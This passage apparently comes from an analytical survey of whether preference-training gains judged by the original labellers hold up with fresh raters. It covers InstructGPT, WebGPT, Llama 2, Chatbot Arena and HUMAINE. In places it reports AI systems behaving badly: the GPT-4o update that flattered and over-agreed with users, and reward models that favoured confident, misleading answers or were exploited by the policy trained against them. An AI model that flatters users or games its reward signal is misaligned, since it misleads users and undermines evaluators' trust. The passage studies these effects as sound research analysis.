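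An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1.40 points of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 come from following instructions, which everyone values, and 0.33 points come from hedging its answers, which the labellers like and a group of outsiders dislikes just as much. In one sixth of the comparisons used to test the reward model, the outputs differ only in how much they hedge. There, the reward model picks the more hedged output, which matches the labellers' choice 58% of the time and the outsiders' choice 42% of the time. It predicts both groups equally well on the other comparisons.

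The reward model's overall accuracy would then be 2.7 points lower for the held-out labellers, almost the same as the loss in the five-fold test. But if reinforcement learning makes the policy hedge in every answer, hedging affects every comparison with GPT-3. The win rate would then be 85% among the training labellers and 74% among the held-out labellers, so a loss of less than 3 points in prediction accuracy would lead to a loss of more than 10 points in win rate.

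If the policy hedged no more than GPT-3 did, its lead would be 1.40 points for both groups and their win rates would be identical, even though the reward model would still be 2.7 points less accurate for the outsiders. Only judgements of the finished policy can distinguish these cases, so the held-out raters' evaluation, despite its missing details, is more informative about the gain than the five-fold test.

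InstructGPT tended to hedge. One prompt asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. The pumpkin would probably explode, but InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit arose partly because they told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", or willingness to admit uncertainty, and the reward model learned to do the same. They don't report how much hedging contributed to the win rates. If their explanation is right, the instruction changed the model's behaviour, and new raters given the same instruction might have rewarded the same habit.

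### What kind of overfitting the test rules out

The two tests are good evidence against severe overfitting to individual labellers. If InstructGPT had only learned to please 40 particular people, new raters would have had little reason to prefer it to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models "aren't simply overfitting" to the labellers' preferences. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), similarly states that they "haven't solely overfit". Both statements allow for a gain that is mostly shared by other raters and partly specific to the original labellers.

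The held-out labellers were not screened, which makes the test somewhat stronger. Screening selected people who agreed with the researchers, so the screened labellers could have had unusual tastes. If those tastes had produced much of the gain, the unscreened labellers should have had a noticeably weaker preference for InstructGPT. The similar results suggest that screening was not the main source of the gain, but without the missing percentages it is hard to say how small its effect was.

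But GPT-3 was easy to beat. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story requests, while InstructGPT began the story. Almost anyone who wanted a story would prefer InstructGPT's answer. InstructGPT also made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should contain only what is in the source. Raters' tastes matter little when improvements are this clear, so the similar win rates are unsurprising. Those rates don't show that two groups would agree as well about two competent assistants that differ mainly in tone, length or caution.

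The test was also close to the original conditions, at the second of the four degrees of separation. The held-out raters did not come from another vendor or a deliberately different culture, and they were not the customers who wrote the prompts. More than 96% of the dataset was in English. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

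Most comparisons in the training data were judged by only one labeller each, so it is hard to find the prompts that people disagree about. An average win rate can also hide this disagreement. Two groups can both prefer InstructGPT overall because it follows ordinary instructions better, but still disagree sharply about its answers to a few political or moral questions.

### Different priorities in training and evaluation

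Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in training because prioritising truthfulness and harmlessness would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request. They left those decisions to later work. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because those were what they "really care about".

The evaluation guide still let raters prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. For borderline cases, it told them to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. It also listed avoiding "overly long or rambling answers" as part of helpfulness, which should have counted against some of InstructGPT's hedging.

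The 85% result is therefore partly a test of new instructions, even though the judges were the original labellers. They still strongly preferred InstructGPT when told to apply different priorities, so the gain didn't depend entirely on the order of priorities they had followed in training. This evidence is limited because many prompts involve no conflict between the priorities. A request for a short story about a bear, for example, rarely forces a choice between a helpful answer and a harmless one. The labellers may also have kept some habits from training after the guide changed.

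The held-out raters probably followed the final evaluation guide. If so, they differed from the training labellers mainly in who they were, whether they had passed the screening test and how much experience they had. If they still put helpfulness first, that could have raised InstructGPT's win rate among them and hidden a difference in taste between the two groups.

### Whose preferences did InstructGPT learn?

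Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular set of labellers doing a paid job under specific instructions, rather than with "human values". They count themselves as a second influence because they wrote those instructions and settled the difficult cases. They say more study is needed of how different instructions and interface designs affect the data and, ultimately, the model.

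OpenAI's customers were a third influence, because their prompts determined which tasks the model practised. A customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The labellers could not see where an output would appear.

The customers were also not a representative sample of people who use language models, so even a perfect survey of them would not have covered the wider public. For most of the project, OpenAI selected them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks.

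The researchers say they aimed only to show that the method could align a model with a specific group of people for a specific application. They do not claim that the labellers, the customers or they themselves were the right group to choose. OpenAI warns that the influence of these groups doesn't guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group. This warning applied to a product already in use. By January 2022, the default models on OpenAI's commercial service were updated InstructGPT models, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method.

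Ouyang and colleagues also question whether models should always be trained to match the average labeller's preferences. They suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the preferences of labellers from that group might deserve more weight. They propose models that can adapt to different groups' preferences, so that people could use one that reflects values they endorse. But such a model could still affect people who had not chosen it, and somebody would have to decide which groups to represent.

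## Have other tests with fresh judges agreed?

Several other projects between 2019 and 2024 checked labellers' judgements against someone else's, with mixed results. In one early project, labellers and researchers clearly wanted different things. Later projects found closer agreement, but developers often changed the baseline or the instructions along with the judges, so few results show how much changing the judges alone mattered.

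### WebGPT's new contractors

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations, in which they searched for sources and wrote an answer themselves, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers. The model learned to imitate the demonstrations. The best version then wrote 64 answers to each new question, and a reward model trained on the comparisons chose one. This method still favours whatever the contractors liked, even though it doesn't use reinforcement learning.

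Fifty-six contractors produced the data, and five of them produced about half of it. Even if the work had been split evenly among those five and evenly among the other 51, the effective number of labellers would be only about 18. The quirks of a few people could therefore have influenced the reward model.

Nakano and colleagues first compared the model's answers with the demonstrators' answers, using the same procedure as for the training comparisons. The raters weren't necessarily the same people, but they applied the criteria behind the reward model. They preferred the model's answer 56% of the time.

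The researchers also compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. They were concerned that their detailed criteria might not match what real users want, so they hired new contractors who did not know those criteria and gave them a much shorter guide. The contractors judged which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more helpful to the person who had asked. The researchers removed WebGPT's citations, since Reddit answers rarely have any and the citations would have shown which answer was the model's. The new contractors preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time.

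The 13-point difference between the two published win rates doesn't show whether the new contractors liked WebGPT more than the original ones did, because the original contractors compared it with the demonstrators' answers and the new ones compared it with Reddit answers. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the original contractors' 56% is a lead of 0.24 over the demonstrators. If they would have preferred the demonstrators' answers to the Reddit answers 70% of the time, a lead of 0.85, they would have preferred WebGPT to Reddit about 75% of the time, and the new contractors' 69% would be a drop of 6 percentage points. If they would have preferred the demonstrators only 60% of the time, the prediction for WebGPT is 66%, and the new contractors were slightly more favourable.

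The instructions and format also differed. The original guide listed unsupported claims first among its criteria, but the new contractors saw no citations, so they couldn't reward WebGPT for its sources. This probably lowered its win rate, but many questions on the forum receive only a few low-effort answers, which would have raised it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that preferences inferred from ratings disagree significantly with those inferred from rankings, so the way people record their opinions can also matter.

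Nakano and colleagues trusted the comparison with the demonstrators more than the one with Reddit answers. In the demonstrator comparison, both answers had references, so raters could check accuracy without being experts, and the detailed instructions made it clearer which criteria they had applied. Both answers also had a similar style, whereas a Reddit answer may be easy to recognise even when neither answer has citations. Finally, people on the forum want original, simplified explanations, which were not among the researchers' criteria.

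These are good reasons if the aim is to measure how well the model meets a known standard, but weaker ones if the aim is to find out whether outsiders share it, because the demonstrators and raters worked from very similar criteria. The Reddit comparison is more informative about outsiders, since new raters still clearly preferred WebGPT's answers without the detailed guide and with the citations removed.

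But neither comparison isolates the gain from preference training. A model that only imitated the demonstrations might also have beaten the Reddit answers. That model is the natural baseline, and the best version of WebGPT, which chose among 64 answers, beat it 68% of the time. The researchers hired the new contractors for the Reddit comparison but not for this one, so we can't tell from the 69% how much of the gain from choosing among 64 answers outsiders would value.

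### Researchers as a check on labellers

Researchers can also judge some of the comparisons themselves. When Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019, they found that their labellers' idea of quality differed from their own. The labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and the model learned to copy heavily. Stiennon and colleagues later wrote that the labellers considered the model's summaries high-quality, but the researchers considered them fairly low-quality. A win rate from those labellers would have overstated the gain as the researchers judged it.

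The agreement rates also suggest that the labellers shared a taste that the researchers did not. When they chose the best of four summaries, two labellers agreed 46 ± 2% of the time and two researchers about 60%. If the groups had the same taste and differed only in how carefully they judged, a labeller and a researcher should have agreed at a rate between these, but they agreed only 38 ± 5% of the time.

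On another of the project's tasks, continuing a text in a positive tone, two labellers agreed 38 ± 2% of the time, and a labeller and a researcher agreed 44 ± 5% of the time. This is consistent with labellers and researchers sharing the same taste, but labellers being less careful than researchers. People may find it easier to agree on what sounds positive than on what makes a good summary.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by training labellers more closely and keeping those who agreed with the researchers. In their main evaluation, labellers agreed with researchers 73 ± 3% of the time and with one another 73 ± 2% of the time, so there was no sign that labellers shared preferences that differed from the researchers'. In WebGPT, labellers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time.

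Stiennon and colleagues also collected several labels for some of their training comparisons. A single labeller matched the researchers 72% of the time, while the most common choice among three labellers matched them 77% of the time. If everyone had the same taste and picked the better summary with probability 0.83, any two people would agree 72% of the time. The majority of three labellers would then be right 92% of the time and match a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. Taking a majority would not have removed disagreement caused by a taste that the labellers shared and the researchers lacked, so individual errors and quirks could explain nearly all of the disagreement between the two groups.

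This is reassuring about those labellers, but the researchers had produced some of the agreement by selecting and training them. The researchers' judgements could show whether labellers had misunderstood the task, but not whether Reddit users wanted the same kind of summary.

An agreement rate also doesn't determine a win rate. Labellers preferred summaries from the largest model trained by Stiennon and colleagues to the reference summaries about 70% of the time. If researchers disagreed with the labellers on 27% of those comparisons, and the labellers had chosen the model's summary in all of them, the researchers' win rate for the model would be 43%. If the labellers had chosen it in half of them, the rate would still be 70%. Researchers who report agreement rates could settle this by also reporting their own win rate on the same comparisons.

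For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recruited workers through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They checked how well the workers wrote, but did not select them for agreement with their own judgments. When the researchers first reviewed who was contributing most, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data.

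Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found 77% agreement on one subset of their data, and with a sampling error of about ±5 points, chance alone can't explain the gap. The lack of selection may explain part of it, and open-ended conversations also leave more room for disagreement than short summaries. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

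The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it had learned from the workers' choices. It probably averaged out individual errors, as the majority vote did. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from individual workers rather than from a taste they all shared.

Bai and colleagues tested the reward model on a separate set of comparisons, meant as an independent standard of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It chose the better answer 86% of the time, but in three cases it confidently preferred a thorough, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers, about US presidential elections, gave the wrong number of electors. People had written some of the test answers, while the reward model had trained only on model-written text, so unfamiliar style may have contributed to these errors.

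The workers also often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, even though the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful. The researchers hadn't expected them to check facts in any depth. New workers hired for the same quick task would probably prefer these answers too, though someone who clicked on the links would value them less.

Bai and colleagues also used a reward model as a fresh judge. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores, a sign of overfitting. But they divided the comparisons, not the workers, so both reward models could have learned the same preferences specific to that pool of workers.

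### Raters from the training pool

Some evaluations keep the original pool of raters but restrict what each person may judge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used this design to test CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained with RLHF to point out errors in code. Its contractors came from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. They wrote their own critiques and compared critiques by people and models without knowing who or what wrote each one. In the evaluation, nobody rated a critique they had written.

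The researchers adopted that rule after finding, while collecting training data, that contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. In a comparison between people and a model, this habit inflates the human score, so removing it makes the comparison fairer to the model.

The rule doesn't remove the bias in the model's favour. CriticGPT's reward model was trained on preferences from the same pool of contractors, so CriticGPT's critiques may have had a tone or level of detail that these contractors particularly liked. Some of this bias may cancel out, because the human critics also came from this pool and may have written in the style its members preferred.

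McAleese and colleagues note that style affects preference rates, so these rates may overestimate a model's performance. For this reason, they also tested critiques on code with known bugs. Raters saw a description of the bug and judged whether each critique had caught it. This judgment depends much less on taste than deciding which critique is more helpful.

For Llama 2-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, it is less clear whether the raters were separate from the labellers. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) used three annotators to judge each comparison on about 4,000 prompts. The largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, for a win rate of about 52% when ties count as half a win. The description of the method covers the prompts, question and rating scale, but not whether these annotators had also supplied some of the 1.4 million comparisons in Meta's training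 data.

Even new annotators may have shared the labellers' preferences, because Meta selected annotators for agreement with its team. In one of four selection tests, candidates graded and ranked answers, and passed if they matched the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their safety evaluation, whose content standards were probably biased towards their models. They also noticed that on some factual questions both models answered correctly and annotators preferred Llama 2-Chat's style, a preference that other people might not share.

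The Llama 2 team used one outside judge, GPT-4, to compare Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, because their own reward model might favour the policy they had optimised against it. Llama 2-Chat's advantage was smaller under GPT-4's judgments than under the reward model's, though its win rate was still above 60%. This suggests that the reward model overstated the gain, but doesn't show how much of the excess came from the labellers' tastes. Some could have come from the policy exploiting the reward model's errors, and GPT-4 has biases of its own.

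Baseline settings also affected the results. Touvron and colleagues had given ChatGPT the same system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) as their own model. When they removed it from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, a change large enough to be mistaken for a difference in taste between raters.

### Judging statements about one's own disagreements

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a model that writes statements intended to win agreement from people with different views. Participants judged the statements by their own opinions, whereas raters in most of these projects had to guess what somebody else would want. The participants agreed more strongly with the full model's statements than with those of a version that lacked part of the training (p = 0.011). The analysis allowed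 for differences between participants, which gives some reason to expect that similar people would share the preference.

The study also measured how divisive the statements were. Participants had started on different sides of a position in about half of the rounds, and in those rounds 65.6% of the full model's statements were less divisive than the initial position.

That percentage probably overstates the model's contribution. The researchers chose these rounds because the initial position divided people, and many other statements on the same topic would have been less divisive. The comparison with the partly trained version avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that training helped.

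### The tests side by side

The table lists the tests roughly by how far removed the judges were from the labellers, with InstructGPT's included for comparison. The researchers are hard to place because they weren't in the labeller pool but had shaped the labellers' instructions. The win rates have different baselines, so a higher figure doesn't mean the judges were more favourable.

| Test | Judges and their separation from the labellers | Sample | Result |
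|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Same pool, but nobody rated their own critiques | Code with naturally occurring errors | Preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time |
| Nakano and colleagues, against demonstrators | Raters following the training procedure | Held-out forum questions | 56% win rate |
| Touvron and colleagues | Three annotators per comparison; link to the labellers not specified | About 4,000 prompts | About 52% win rate against ChatGPT |
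| InstructGPT | New people from the same vendors, without screening | Customer prompts; number of raters not reported | Similar preferences to the labellers' |
| Nakano and colleagues, against Reddit | New people with different instructions | Forum questions, with citations removed | 69% win rate |
| Ziegler and colleagues | The researchers | Choices among four summaries | 38% agreement with labellers (chance: 25%) |
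| Stiennon and colleagues | The researchers, who had selected labellers for agreement | Summaries from the main evaluation | 73% agreement with labellers (chance: 50%) |
| Bai and colleagues | The researchers, who had not selected workers for agreement | About 320 comparisons | About 63% agreement with workers (chance: 50%) |
| *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* | Participants judging statements on their own disagreements | Rounds that began with participants divided | 65.6% of statements less divisive than the initial position |

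## What happens when public votes both train and rank models?

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Researchers at UC Berkeley and other universities launched it in 2023, and its operators have since renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or for a tie. Developers can obtain some of these prompts and votes and train on them, so the same self-selected public can be both the labeller pool and the raters.

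### How Arena ranks models, and who votes

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly if both were compared with the same other models. It converts the results to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate. Arena counts only votes that people cast before the site reveals the models' names.

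Voters judge answers to their own questions, but the site doesn't recruit them to match a wider population, as some other rankings do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site's users lean towards software developers, which may explain a surplus of puzzles and maths problems. In one release of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so one model can gain on another simply because different people are voting.

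Sacra's investor research piece *Arena owns model feedback loop* puts the total at 82 million votes by June 2026. With so many votes, individual quirks should largely average out, but the effect of what kind of person visits such a site ($c$ in the earlier formula) remains.

Arena no longer relies only on votes. It also ranks agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 describes an AI judge that determines whether an agent's commands failed. This measure depends much less on visitors' tastes.

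### What developers receive

When Arena runs a model through the developer's own servers, the developer sees every prompt that visitors send to it. Under LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, developers who tested an unreleased model also received its rating and samples of up to 20% of the votes. In September 2025 LMArena stated that it gave these developers conversation data "to help them improve their models". The operators also publish part of the data for anyone to use, and they continue to do so under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

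A developer can use the prompts to practise on the questions that visitors ask. Of the prompts that Arena sent in December 2024 to models made by the AI company Cohere, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, so new votes don't always involve new prompts. A developer can also train on the votes, which record visitors' preferences, and so use the visitors as labellers.

Arena voters are still held-out raters for a developer who uses no arena data. A leaderboard can therefore include some models that have learned from its voters and others that haven't, and outsiders usually can't tell them apart. LMArena acknowledges that developers differ in how they use and value human preferences, so any advantages specific to this group of voters are unlikely to cancel out across the leaderboard.

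Access to the data was uneven too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. In their reply to the study, Arena's operators disputed a similar figure and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues have a separate category for models with public weights but restrictive licences, which received 29.7% of the data. Together, the two categories received 38.6%.

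### Training on arena data

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to find out how much Arena data helps. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps on batches of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples per copy. Arena battles supplied 0% of the training data for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, maths and code.

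The researchers then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

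The win rate rose by 112%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the first copy trailed Llama by 1.18 points and the third was level with it. Three quarters of that improvement came with the first 30% of arena data. With 500 prompts, the sampling error on each win rate is about ±4 percentage points, which is too small to explain the rise.

Training on arena data produced no gain on MMLU, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefits of arena data are "highly specific" and don't carry over to broader abilities. The MMLU scores are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether people like a model's answers. If training had made the answers clearer to everyone, everyone would share the whole gain, but it wouldn't appear in the MMLU scores.

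It would have helped to train a fourth copy on the same amount of open-ended chat from another source, since any such data might have improved a model otherwise trained on maths, code and set instructions. It would also have helped if people from outside Arena had compared the three copies using their own prompts.

Arena objected that the experiment involved no human votes and so doesn't support a claim about its leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from existing models and may not hold for one that has just trained on arena data. It also hides a good deal of disagreement over individual comparisons. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o, judging in the ArenaHard format, ranked 20 models almost exactly as Arena voters did, yet picked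 the voters' choice in only 68% of individual comparisons. A model could learn to please voters without scoring better with GPT-4o, or the reverse.

The training method also limits the result. The copies learned to imitate example answers, and nobody fitted a reward model to the votes. The experiment therefore shows that training on arena data can greatly raise the scores an AI judge gives a model on arena prompts. It doesn't measure how much more human voters would favor a model trained on their preferences, or how much of that gain would carry over to other people.

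### Private versions and the Llama 4 entry

Developers can also use public votes to choose between versions of a model. Arena lets developers enter unreleased versions under code names and tells them the scores privately. Singh and colleagues asked anonymous models who had made them, and counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, as with the checkpoints discussed earlier.

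The two sides disagree about the size of this effect, but less than their exchange suggests. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, a formula in the study puts the average boost at 17.7 points, but that formula gives an upper limit. The exact average is about 14 points if errors are normally distributed, and Arena calculated about 11. A boost of 11 or 14 points would turn an even match into a win rate of about 52%. Singh and colleagues got much larger boosts when they simulated versions that differed in quality, but Arena replied that those results depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed.

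Arena's main defence is that any boost from luck disappears as new visitors vote, and that any remaining boost must come from a better model. Its rules now reflect the first point. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that developers tested before release keeps a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. But the new votes come from the same public, so they confirm only that the model is better by that public's standards.

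Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model whose true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the variance comes from qualities that everyone values, and half from qualities that only Arena's voters like. With enough votes to make luck negligible, the top-scoring version will lead the average one by about 40 points. Its expected lead is only 20 points among outsiders who are indifferent to the qualities that only Arena's voters like. New Arena votes would still show a lead of about 40 points.

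The best-known dispute over a version made for Arena concerned Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement gave the model an Arena score of 1417 and attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what the site expected. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. AINews reports that this version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one.

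The case shows that a leaderboard score can belong to a model that the public can't download. It is weaker evidence of a gain specific to Arena's voters. The same public voted on both versions, so the gap between them may combine improvements that other raters would also prefer with ones that appeal only to Arena's voters. Neither company said in its statement whether Meta trained the entry on arena votes. A panel from outside Arena could have separated the two kinds of gain by comparing both versions.

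### Reward models scored and validated on one public

The same overlap can affect research on training methods. Developers want to know which reward model will produce the best policy without training a policy with each one. Frick and colleagues built a benchmark for this, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part uses 16,038 Arena votes from 6,120 people to measure how often a reward model picks the answer the voter chose. Another part uses no votes because its tasks, such as maths and coding, have answers that a program can check.

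To see whether the benchmark predicts success, the researchers trained a policy with each of nine reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the others. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation. Over six days in September 2024, Arena's visitors cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine copies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models.

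The copies scored between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. The best copy beat the original by 38 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Four copies scored slightly below the original. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and these scores. The best predictor of the scores was how often a reward model had agreed with Arena's voters.

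Arena's visitors therefore supplied both the benchmark and the result that validated it. The same collection of 50,000 battles also supplied the benchmark's votes and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts. This can matter even if few people voted both times. If Arena's visitors share preferences, a reward model that captures them will do well on the benchmark and will also train a policy that later visitors like.

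A simple model shows how much of the correlation could depend on those visitors. Suppose that benchmark accuracy and Arena score both reflect a shared part and a pool-specific part, which vary independently from one reward model to another, and that sampling error in the final scores is negligible. If the shared part accounts for a fraction $w$ of the variance in the Arena scores, the correlation among people who are indifferent to the pool-specific part is

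$$r_{\text{outsiders}} = r_{\text{Arena}}\sqrt{w}$$

When $w = 1/2$, 0.77 becomes 0.54. Among people with tastes opposite to the voters', it becomes $r_{\text{Arena}}(2w-1)$, which is zero for this value of $w$. Arena votes alone are not enough to determine $w$.

Two other results suggest that the shared part is not small. Scores on the checkable tasks, which voters' tastes had not influenced, also predicted success with voters, although less well. When the researchers corrected the Arena scores for answer style, the correlations with the vote-based measures fell only slightly, and those with the checkable tasks didn't change. But that correction covers only the style features its designers measured.

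The correlation is also uncertain. With nine reward models, a value of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, and the highest of many correlations tends to be partly due to chance.

The votes, which Frick and colleagues describe as "an unbiased estimate of real-world human preference", are better evidence about Arena's visitors than about people in general. A developer who wants a high Arena rank has good reason to use PPE, but one building a product for nurses or schoolchildren would want those users to judge the nine policies. Choosing a reward model by its agreement with Arena votes also gives the voters some influence over training, even if the developer never trains on the votes.

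### ChatGPT's users as labellers and raters

A company can create the same overlap with its own users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update a few days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had trained and tested the update.

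The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with changes involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Because several things changed and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

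Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing its results with the old model's. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off" in tone and style, but nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

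ChatGPT's users supplied part of the training signal and then judged the result, partly by clicking the same buttons. OpenAI has not published win rates or said whether any of the same individuals did both. Even if none did, the test group came from the same population as the labellers, so the test could not reveal a taste that ChatGPT's users share.

But those users were also the target population. If the test group was typical, its approval accurately measured what users liked in the short term, and there may have been no gain specific to that pool. New raters from elsewhere might have approved too, since flattery appeals to nearly everyone. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing on short-term feedback and overlooking how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Replacing the raters would not have corrected this, because the fault was in what the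 test measured.

The expert testers were different people from the users, and they also applied a different standard, because they knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Their doubts can't show which difference mattered. OpenAI said afterwards that it would give such doubts more weight and would block a launch over them even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an extra round of testing by volunteer users before some releases.

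## How much do groups of people disagree about which model is better?

Few of the tests with fresh judges recorded enough about those judges to show whether, for example, older people prefer different models from younger ones. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected such data with a method they call HUMAINE. They had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models, and recorded each person's age, ethnicity and politics. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits people for research and supplied the participants. The company therefore gains if its panels reveal things that website visitors' votes miss. It has published the data, so others can check the results.

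HUMAINE's participants rated finished models, so the study measures how much groups disagree about the same models, but not how much any developer's labellers overstated a gain.

### How HUMAINE compares groups

Petrova and colleagues recruited people from 22 groups, or strata, in the US and UK. Each country had three age bands (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over) and four ethnic groups. There were also three political groups in the US and five in the UK. One person could belong to an age, an ethnic and a political stratum.

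Participants chose their own topic and talked to two unnamed models side by side, with each message going to both. After at least three turns (the median was six), they picked an overall winner or declared a tie. They did the same for four narrower qualities: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and safety. This gave 119,890 judgements, or about 24,000 on each of the five questions.

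An algorithm mostly paired models whose contest was hard to predict. To correct for the different opponents each model faced, the researchers used an extended Bradley-Terry model that also allows for ties and for the rater's groups. Model A's advantage over model B with a given rater is

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_A - \Delta u_B)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's baseline skill, and $\Delta u$ is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities that A wins, the two tie, and B wins are in the ratio $e^{\eta} : \nu : e^{-\eta}$, where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Excluding ties, the odds that A wins are $e^{2\eta}$, so one unit of $\eta$ equals two points on the Bradley-Terry scale used so far.

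The statistical model is hierarchical, which means that it estimates all the groups together and shrinks each group's adjustment towards zero unless the data support it. It starts by assuming that group differences are small. By a rough calculation, this corresponds to an age group shifting a close contest between two models by about 3 percentage points. Thousands of comparisons can override the assumption, but the method tends to understate disagreement rather than overstate it. For the overall ranking, the researchers weighted the groups to match census data.

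### Age mattered more than politics or ethnicity

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues counted how many places apart a model's rank in one group and its overall rank were, then averaged these counts. The average was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups.

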